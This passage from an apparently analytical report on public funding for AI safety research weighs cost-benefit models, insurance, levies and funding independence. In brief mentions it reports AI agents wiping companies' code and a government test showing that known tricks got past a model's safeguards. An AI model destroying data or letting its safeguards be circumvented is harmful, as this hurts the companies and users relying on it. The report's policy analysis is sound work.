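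Jones supports the large numbers with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP in the pandemic while facing a death rate of around 0.3%. The comparison shows that people will accept a large loss to avoid a deadly risk. However, Covid was already killing people, and much of the loss came from people staying at home rather than from spending. Jones also says there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

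### When the answer is zero

A third of the simulations gave an answer of zero. In Jones's full model, spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar does enough good to justify its cost:

αNφδ₀ × βV / u′(y) > 1

The first part, αNφδ₀, is how quickly the first spending lowers the risk. The second is the value of people's remaining life after the danger passes, measured in consumption today. V is the satisfaction from that life, β discounts it because it lies in the future, and u′(y) is the satisfaction from a little more consumption now.

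At baseline, αN is 6.93 and φδ₀ is 0.5%. The value of life falls from 180 to about 122 because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, and because it is discounted at 1% a year. Multiplying the three gives about 4.2. Jones reports 3, which comes from an approximation, while 4.2 was calculated for this report from the exact formula.

The value is proportional to the initial risk, so if nothing else changes, it falls to 1 at a risk of about 0.24%. Below that, the best amount to spend is zero. At a risk of 0.3%, the same equation gives 2.7% of GDP, or more than $800 billion a year. These thresholds are also the author's calculations. No forecaster can tell a 0.24% risk of extinction from a 0.3% risk, but that difference raises the recommended spending from zero to more than the four largest technology companies' capital expenditure for 2026.

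If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the value would fall from 4.2 to about 0.85, and the best amount to spend would again be zero.

### A problem with the costs

Jones's baseline plan fails a cost-benefit test that uses his own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, based on GDP of $85,000 per person. The spending would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

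The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which contains the equations above. The spending curve measures income in units of ten years' GDP, but the value of life is in units of one year's consumption. In ten-year units, a life is worth 18, not 180, so the draft makes ten years of spending look ten times cheaper than it is.

Correcting this lowers the baseline test value from 4.2 to 0.42, which means the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%. Jones's 8.3% of GDP would apply to a 5% risk instead of 0.5%, and his 15.8% to a 10% risk instead of 1%. By a rough calculation, the best amount would be zero in more than four fifths of his simulations. These corrected figures are the author's, and Jones has not endorsed them.

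The simple rule needs the same correction. Spread over ten years, its 1.8% of GDP becomes 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion.

Very large spending could still be justified if the risk is high enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, the corrected model would support spending between 8% and 16% of GDP. But the model uses the risk over the next ten years only, and Jones quotes the survey's figures without a time limit. With his baseline values, the corrected model does not support his claim that even a 1% risk justifies such spending.

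### What the model can say about research

The assumed effectiveness of the spending matters as much as the risk. Nobody has measured how much of the danger spending a year's GDP would remove, and no past programme is similar enough in kind or size to provide an estimate. Jones therefore tries nearly every value from 0% to 99%, which shows how sensitive the answer is to this assumption but not which value is right.

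The shape of the curve is also a guess, and it is probably too pessimistic about small sums. At baseline, $10 billion would lower the total risk by only about one part in 9,000. In most fields, people do the cheap and effective things first. A few million dollars of testing might expose a dangerous fault that another hundred million would not have made easier to find. If AI safety is like that, the first few billion dollars could be well worth spending even where Jones's curve implies spending nothing. But early money can also go to research that leads nowhere.

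Jones's figures cover all kinds of mitigation, of which research is only one. Others could include guarding models against theft, monitoring for new diseases, enforcing an international agreement or paying companies to delay a risky product. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and also discusses international controls like those on nuclear weapons. A country could follow his advice to spend 1% of GDP on mitigation and put only a small fraction of it into research.

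A long-run optimum is also a poor guide to next year's budget. Dividing $310 billion among the roughly 1,100 people in the broad count of AI safety workers for 2025 would give each about $280 million. The field would need time to train people and set up laboratories before it could use even a small part of the money. Jones's model has no such delay, because people in it spend the same share of GDP every year.

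### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, who helped write the model of an AI race described above, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley use the same value-of-life method to test whether a particular package of measures would be worth its cost to the United States. They do not look for the ideal amount to spend.

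The package covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine.
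2. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves an average of at least 181,500 of the 330 million people in the United States.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values. They count only American lives, and they assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit at the end. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

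The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This is a judgement, and they say they don't have the space to defend it fully. The estimate also covers the whole package, so someone could accept it because of the pandemic measures and still think the AI spending would achieve nothing.

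AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, of the package. Biological defence takes most of the rest, including more than $120 billion to build and run a network that looks for new pathogens in water and sewage. AI gets about 3% of the itemised budget but is the largest of the three dangers in the estimates Shulman and Thornley use, which come from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the risk over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative.

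On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly over the century, the risk from AI in the next decade would be about 1%, and the money would have to reduce that risk by one part in 700. These are again the author's calculations.

This calculation and Jones's both start from a risk of about 1% over ten years and a similar value of life, but they differ on how much the spending would lower the risk. On Jones's curve, $10 billion lowers it by one part in 9,000, which is too little to pay for itself. Someone who thinks a decade of well-chosen research could achieve at least 13 times that reduction should support spending the $10 billion. That is not a demanding standard for a field that had little money until recently, but there is no direct evidence that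 the research would meet it.

Neither calculation counts people who haven't been born. Counting them would raise the amount worth spending, as the last row of Jones's table shows. Shulman and Thornley leave them out because many voters would not accept very large sacrifices for future generations, and because they think the package is worthwhile even when only people alive today are counted.

### Accidents short of catastrophe

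A case for safety research doesn't have to involve extinction. A break-even analysis starts with the cost of a programme and works out how much harm it would have to prevent to be worth that cost. This suits AI because analysts only have to judge whether the programme could believably prevent that much harm, not forecast how much it will prevent.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a break-even study of a national research programme in March 2026. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) describes the study as a test of whether a major investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under various plausible assumptions. RAND published a related report in October 2025 on what must be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost.

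As an invented example, suppose AI causes 100 serious incidents a year, each costing $500 million, for a total of $50 billion. A $10 billion programme that prevented 2% of this damage would save $1 billion a year and, ignoring discounting, cover its cost in ten years. If the damage were $5 billion a year, the programme would have to prevent 20% of it to cover its cost in the same time. Preventing 1,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each, would also cover the cost.

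Frequent accidents of this size are plausible. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, describes incidents that have already happened, such as AI agents wiping companies' code. Jackson expects more of them as companies connect agents to complicated systems in which one failure can set off another. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in such systems however good the safety devices are. Earlier RAND work he cites sketched AI incidents costing millions to billions of dollars.

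Jackson argues that a country should care about the benefits of AI minus the damage from accidents, so a country that adopts AI later but handles failures well could end up ahead of one that adopts it first. This is a good argument for spending on safety, but a weaker one for spending on research, because most of what he recommends concerns how people use AI and recover from failures. For example, a hospital can keep paper records as a backup without any new research.

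A break-even study shows whether a programme would be worth its cost to the country. To show that the government should pay, the study would have to leave out the harm that companies would have prevented anyway.

Jackson acknowledges gifts to RAND from AI safety funders such as Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Longview, though RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

### Costing the work

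Estimates built from a list of tasks don't require putting a value on a catastrophe. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, worked out what CAISI would need to do the jobs the Trump administration has given it. IFP grouped the jobs into four areas, estimated the staff needed for each, and checked its numbers with evaluation organisations and against the UK AI Security Institute.

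| Part of the budget | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing | About $32 million |
| Total | Up to $84 million |

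Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A reduced version of CAISI, with basic tests and little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the White House requested for fiscal 2027. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year by adding part of a two-year, $10 million loan to a $10 million appropriation. The loan probably explains why published figures for the budget differ.

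This is the most detailed estimate, and another researcher could check it by changing the assumed number of staff or their pay. But IFP calculates only what a set of jobs would cost, not what the results would be worth. If the administration's plan leaves out something important, the $84 million doesn't cover it. Most of the money, like most of CAISI's present budget, would pay for testing and standards instead of research.

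IFP also notes that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States gave it the same share of government spending as Britain gives its institute. That is ten times the task-based estimate. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so there is no particular reason to scale the budget with the size of the government.

The New Lines Institute (2026), another American think tank, recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on research into "neuro-symbolic" systems for uses where a failure could be dangerous. These systems combine machine learning with explicit rules and logic. The proposed $300 million a year is almost five times the NSF's estimated spending on robustness and interpretability. The proposal is based on the view that today's most versatile machine learning isn't reliable enough for the most sensitive work. Someone who expects ordinary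 models to become reliable, or who prefers another remedy, would spend the money differently.

### A fixed share of research

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and other researchers proposed that a third of spending on AI research and development should go to safety and ethics. A fixed share is easy to understand, and safety budgets would grow with the work that creates the risks.

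A third of the US government's spending on non-defence AI research would be about $1.1 billion a year, close to Shulman and Thornley's figure. The NSF would provide about $265 million of that. In the Federation of American Scientists' sample, which predates the proposal, trustworthy AI of every kind got 10 to 15% of the NSF's AI money in a typical year. The agency would have had to double or triple that share to reach a third.

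The companies would have to change much more. A third of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing bills for 2025 would be $7.7 billion, more than three times the high estimate of their total safety spending, although some of that computing serves customers. Outsiders can't tell whether any leading company has moved towards the target, because most don't publish their safety budgets.

The one-third figure is a rule of thumb. A company that doubled its research budget would have to double its safety spending, whether the extra research was on dangerous new abilities or on making chatbots cheaper to run. A company could also meet the target by relabelling product work, such as training a model to follow instructions, as safety. The rule would work best with a strict public definition of what counts as safety spending.

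### Comparing the estimates

The table converts each estimate to a yearly amount. The Jones figures are for the US economy, where 1% of GDP is $310 billion.

| Estimate | Yearly amount | What it pays for | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline as published in the draft | About $4.9 trillion | Anything that lowers extinction risk from AI | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and a life is worth 180 units of ten-year income |
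| Jones, baseline with the units corrected | Zero | The same | The same effectiveness, with a risk of only 1% |
| Jones, simple rule as published in the draft | About $560 billion | The same | Spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% |
| Jones, simple rule with the units corrected | About $56 billion | The same | The same elasticity, with spending spread over ten years |
| One-third proposal, US non-defence research | About $1.1 billion | Safety and ethics research | The need for safety work grows in line with AI research |
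| Shulman and Thornley, AI part | Up to $1 billion | Safety research and governance | The money lowers AI risk by at least one part in 700 |
| New Lines Institute | $300 million | Neuro-symbolic research | Ordinary machine learning will stay too unreliable for sensitive uses |
| IFP, fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | Testing, standards, monitoring and advice | The administration's list of tasks is the right one |
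| IFP, limited CAISI | $26 million | Basic tests and standards | The government can leave many secondary tasks undone |

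## Is public funding the right remedy?

A market failure gives the government a reason to act, but not necessarily to fund research. Suppose a developer knows how to stop its image generator from making sexual pictures of real people, but leaves the filter off because some customers prefer it that way. A fine or a successful lawsuit might persuade the developer to turn the filter on, but a research grant would not help, because the developer already has the knowledge it needs.

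Public grants suit research that companies neglect because rivals could use the results. Other failures need different tools, although many of those tools work better when they are based on good research.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

If companies won't pay for findings that their rivals can use, someone else has to pay, or the companies have to share the cost. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) matches the form of payment to how well the funder can describe the result it wants. When nobody knows what will work, the NSF can make small, fast grants. An earlier scheme of this kind produced transformative results in more than 10% of its projects, according to an assessment that Kraprayoon quotes.

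When a government can describe the finished product it wants, such as a secure computing cluster for training large models, it can offer a prize or promise in advance to buy the product. It then pays only if someone succeeds, but only organisations with enough money to do the work first can compete.

Liability, taxes or rules are the right remedy when a product harms people other than its buyer and seller, because they give the company a reason to prevent the harm. If the problem is that buyers can't judge a product's quality, they need independent tests and disclosure. For example, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) reports that the US standards agency NIST has tested facial recognition software since 2017, ranking products by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Developers submit their software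 voluntarily, and buyers can compare the results.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that standard disclosures would help insurers, auditors, investors and large buyers treat AI risk as a financial risk. It doesn't claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

When AI companies are racing, the remedy is requirements that bind every competitor. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business customer, a weak rule could make products less safe. Tsoy does not find this effect when several businesses compete and bargain with the provider. Because the models disagree and neither has been checked against a real AI rule, there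 is reason to monitor what happens after a rule takes effect.

| Failure | Remedy | What a grant alone would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can use the findings | Grants, shared computing or prizes | Little, if companies would not have paid for the work |
| The harm falls on outsiders | Liability, taxes or rules | Companies may have no reason to use the findings |
| Buyers can't judge safety | Independent tests and disclosure | Buyers still can't tell which companies use the findings |
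| Developers race each other | Requirements for all of them | A careful developer still falls behind |

Rules and lawsuits often depend on earlier research, though. A regulator can't require models to pass a test for deception until somebody invents a reliable one, and a court can't easily call a precaution reasonable if nobody knows whether it works. Much of the benefit of publicly funded evaluation research may therefore come through rules and lawsuits.

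### Compulsory insurance

A government could also make AI companies pay jointly for safety research by requiring them to buy insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, set out the idea in December 2025.

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by charging risky customers more, inspecting their work, refusing cover to those who skip precautions, or funding safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than the reduced care causes.

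Trout expected the main problem to be companies too poor to pay for the damage they cause. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, while many start-ups could not. But he concluded that the race for customers, spillovers from research and founders' overconfidence probably mattered at least as much.

A single insurer for all the leading developers could help with those problems. It competes with none of them and gains from a safety method whichever of them uses it. Suppose a method for detecting deception cost $20 million and cut each developer's expected claims by $10 million. No developer would buy it alone, but an insurer covering five of them would save $50 million in claims.

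This depends on how the government writes the requirement. Trout recommends several conditions:

- It should apply only to the few most advanced developers and to named catastrophic risks. Insurers already sell cover for routine AI errors, and a broad policy would spread their attention thinly.
- Each developer should need about $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusions for disasters such as a failure of critical infrastructure. With only $100 million at stake, insurers could wait for accidents instead of studying how to prevent them.
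- Developers should not be able to use a "pure captive", an insurance company that they own and that covers only them. The largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and pay for nothing jointly.
- The insurer should have a strong financial rating, so that it can pay a very large claim and resist pressure to charge too little.

Trout also prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Under the usual negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then save money by keeping normal practice undemanding, so it would have less interest in research that raises the standard.

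The ordinary insurance market probably wouldn't supply this much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. He thinks the market would probably fail above $500 million. He wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He also wants governments to threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

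American nuclear power companies did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up an institute to inspect plants and share good practice, and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses its inspections to set premiums. The operators already had liability insurance from another company when the accident happened, so the example is better evidence for inspection by peers than for insurance in general. A federal regulator with the power to revoke licences also backed the arrangement.

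As a rough estimate, at a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year, or $1 billion for five developers. Most of that would have to go into reserves for claims. If the insurer spent a tenth on research, it would have $100 million a year, more than the NSF's estimated $64 million for robustness and interpretability. The premium and the research share are both assumptions, and a mutual could well charge less.

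The hardest practical problem is setting premiums, because insurers do not yet have losses from a catastrophic AI accident to base them on. Trout replies that insurers can still charge according to a company's size and line of business, and can require particular safeguards before offering cover. This approach would be crude, but it would make developers pay something now for a danger they might prefer to ignore.

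Insurance would also leave important research unfunded. Trout doesn't expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' current products, and he says public grants remain essential. Insurance relies on lawsuits, so it does little about harm that is small for each person or hard to trace. For example, a rejected job applicant who never learns that an algorithm was biased won't make a claim.

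### Levies and required shares

A levy is simpler. The government charges AI companies and gives the money to a research fund, as with the tax on AI chips that Jones suggests. A levy raising $1 billion a year, about what Shulman and Thornley propose for AI, would equal roughly 0.14% of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026.

A levy stops companies from leaving their rivals to pay for safety and ethics research. It also gives researchers more independence than donations would, because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes the findings. But a levy on chips taxes a hospital's computers at the same rate as a frontier laboratory's, and developers could move some of their computing to countries without one.

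Trout also objects that under flat charges, careful and careless companies pay the same rate. For example, a fixed tax on each barrel of oil provides most of the money for the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims of spills. Trout considers funds of this kind the worst form of insurance for encouraging care, and reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

That criticism is weaker against a levy for research. A compensation fund covers costs that companies would otherwise face, which can make them less careful. A research levy would leave companies just as liable as before. It wouldn't reward good behaviour, but it would pay for knowledge that regulators and other developers could use.

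If a law imposed on companies the one-third share for safety and ethics that Bengio and other researchers proposed, the companies would still control the research agenda, even if they didn't relabel product work as safety. They might expand the research they already do and avoid awkward questions about their own products. A government could reduce this problem by requiring companies to send part of the required amount to an independent fund, which would make that part a levy.

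Governments could also require a result instead of a level of spending, as the minimum safety level in Tsoy's model does. Companies can then look for the cheapest way to comply. This works only if a regulator can measure the result, as it often can with bias in a hiring tool. A spending requirement may be easier to enforce when the concern is a model's willingness to deceive its developers years from now, though it guarantees less.

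Public funders could reserve a share of their own AI research budgets for safety without any new law. Kraprayoon says US agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance (checking that systems work as intended). CSIS counts roughly $3.3 billion for AI research outside defence, so moving that share would take $165 million to $330 million a year from other AI research.

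### Does public research money replace private money?

If a government funds work that companies would have done anyway, it saves the companies money and adds no research. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from other fields. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) compares privately funded research with earlier government funding for the same industry or firm, using data on industries across OECD countries and firms in France.

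Moretti and colleagues found that public research money attracted private money. In the working paper version of their study, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. Companies also employed more research staff, so they weren't just paying higher wages. Because governments may favour industries that are already growing, simply comparing public and private spending would be misleading. The study therefore used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's commercial prospects.

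Applying that percentage to AI safety would be a mistake. A 10% rise in the NSF's estimated $64 million is $6.4 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spend perhaps $370 million to $2.4 billion a year on safety, and 4.3% of that is $16 million to $103 million. Each extra public dollar would then bring in between $2.50 and $16 of company money, which is hard to believe.

Moretti and colleagues also looked at how government research money affected private research spending in the same firm or industry, where a company might reuse the staff and equipment. AI safety grants go largely to universities and non-profits. A defence ministry may also buy the product that comes out of the research, while no government has promised to buy a solution to AI deception. The study shows that public money doesn't have to replace private money, but it can't show what will happen in AI safety.

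The risk that public grants will replace private spending probably varies by subject. Companies already pay for research on human feedback because it improves their products, so a grant for that work could easily replace their money. They have much less reason to study how AI systems from different companies interact. A funder that wants to add to private research should start with subjects like that.

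Public money can also raise researchers' pay without producing much more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* points out that most research spending goes on salaries, while the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. It used US wage surveys and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. It concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. For example, if a funder increases its budget by 10% and pay rises 4% as a result, it gets only about 6% more research.

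If public grants raise researchers' wages, companies without a grant have to pay more as well, so some may cut their own research. The grants are too small to change what AI engineers earn in general, but they could raise pay in the much smaller safety field. The safety workforce grew by about 22% in 2025, while philanthropic funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Unless the workforce also triples, some of the new money will have to go on higher pay, computing or work in later years.

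### Are there enough good researchers?

Recent grant rounds only partly support the claim some people make that AI safety is short of talent rather than money. The UK's Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of the more than 800 applications it received, but 59% of the 101 that reached the final stage. The low overall rate suggests fierce competition for money, although strong proposals seem to have had a good chance.

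The much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Manifund reports that the fund's first round made eight awards from more than 100 applicants, also a success rate below 8%, for a total of $132,000. The awards averaged $16,500, too little to support a full-time researcher for long, so the applicants may not have been the people who would compete for a university post.

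Two larger funders are giving more than they had planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round after estimating $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons expected to advise on $15 million to $25 million in its first round and now expects grants of about $45 million. Their evaluators evidently found plenty to support, but both funds also had generous donors, so the increase doesn't prove that strong proposals were going unfunded.

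In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began inviting founders to start new AI safety organisations, offering between $200,000 and more than $200 million. This suggests that it is short of promising organisations to fund, because a funder with a long queue of them would have less need to advertise for new ones. The scarcest people may be those who can lead a research group, since new graduates need someone to supervise their work.

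None of these numbers can settle the question, because funders may reject a proposal because it is weak or because the money has run out. Funders could help by publishing how many rejected proposals their reviewers had judged good enough to fund.

A shortage of people would be a reason to fund training before larger projects. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) examined this choice for research in general. Kraprayoon proposes an NSF fellowship costing about $40 million a year, or $5 million to $10 million for a pilot. It would support doctoral students and recent graduates. It would also hire researchers for fixed terms to run fast grants, adding people who can judge proposals. A doctorate takes years, so the fellowship would produce few new supervisors before the 2030s.

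Researchers also need steady funding after they are trained. The United States doubled its medical research budget in the five years to 2003 and then held it roughly level. Young scientists who trained during the expansion could not count on the same growth when they applied for their first grants. AI safety could have the same problem if the giving expected in 2026 turns out to be a peak.

### Pay, computing and findings that speed up AI

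Public bodies can't match what AI companies offer. The Institute for Progress's figure for a technical employee at CAISI is $350,000 a year, half the lowest cost assumed earlier for a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. Philanthropically funded groups also compete for the same people. Geoffrey Irving, who used to lead research at the UK institute, now leads Resolution.

A lack of computing power is an even larger obstacle for some projects. The NSF runs a pilot that gives researchers access to shared computers, but it offers only a fraction of the computing power that leading companies have, according to *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Public funders therefore do best with research that doesn't need the largest models, such as theory, some interpretability work and studies of how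 AI products affect people.

For research that does need the largest models, Kraprayoon proposes a consortium led by the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA. Companies would provide computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, shared rights to inventions and early access to the results. This might be the cheapest way to get access, but it would give the companies a say in which problems the researchers study.

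Some safety findings help developers build stronger AI. Kraprayoon's own priorities include the science of scaling, which studies the abilities that models gain as they grow. This research could help regulators anticipate dangerous abilities, but it could also help companies plan their next models. Public funding might make this problem worse, because universities usually publish their results.

Funders can usefully ask whether a company would gladly pay for a project itself. If so, a grant is more likely both to replace private money and to speed up product development. A company would gladly pay for a cheaper way to train chatbots, but probably not for a better test for bias in benefit decisions. This check is imperfect because nobody can predict every use of basic research, so funders may also need to keep a few results confidential.

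### Who controls the money

Public research programmes can lose support after an election. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers that spring. Brookings recommends that Congress establish the AI testing agency permanently in law, with well-paid, non-partisan experts. A law would make the agency harder to abolish, but Congress could still cut its funding. Paying multi-year grants upfront would protect researchers better, though it would also make it harder for the funder to stop a failing project.

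Company contributions can make a public programme larger but less independent. OpenAI, for example, helps fund the Alignment Project. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at the company, said the field needs independent teams and that the project complements OpenAI's internal work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. She may well be right, but officials who hope for another contribution have a reason to avoid embarrassing a backer, even if the backer never asks them to.

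When a public body chooses the projects, as the NSF did in its fairness programme with Amazon, companies lose their most direct form of influence. A compulsory levy would go further, because the companies would have to keep paying. At the least, a programme should be able to continue if any one company leaves.

Foundations have conflicts of interest too. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team, according to Manifund. The foundation could still fund excellent research, but it would be a poor choice as the only funder of a study that might persuade regulators to restrict OpenAI's products.

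Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this conflict by giving away its shares in AI companies. It announced this policy, which also covers Good Ventures, on 22 October 2026. The policy is a real safeguard because any profit goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, which plays no part in AI policy grants. However, it applies only "by default", which allows exceptions, and it doesn't remove personal ties between grantmakers and the companies.

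Astralis has a stricter funding rule. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This protects its independence but rules out many of the people most able and willing to give.

Governments can have conflicts of interest too. Britain funds AI safety research and also backs British AI companies through its Sovereign AI Unit. A researcher whose findings threaten one of those companies would be safer with philanthropic funding as well as public funding.

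### Work that only a government can do

Some safety work needs secret information. To test whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, testers have to know which of its answers are correct, and a university can't publish or even hold much of that knowledge. Protecting a model from foreign spies is easier with intelligence about how those spies operate. CNAS lists access to classified material, neutrality and continuity as the advantages of federal research on AI standards and tests.

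Companies can invite outside assessors, but only governments can also use the law to require every developer to admit them, publish the results or delay a release. So far the US government has relied heavily on cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. That November, according to Brookings, the institute reported that publicly known tricks could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests were useful, but voluntary agreements are least effective with developers that want to hide problems.

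Public money is unlikely to replace private money for testing that requires state secrets and legal powers, because companies have neither. This is a strong argument for publicly funding a capable testing body. It doesn't justify every research grant, since most work on interpretability, robustness or fairness needs no state secrets.

Legal powers could also help outside researchers. A university team studying a hiring tool may need the company's records of real applicants more than another $500,000. A law could give approved researchers access to such records while protecting applicants' privacy. It would cost far less than a large grant programme and would let researchers answer questions that they couldn't answer with funding alone.
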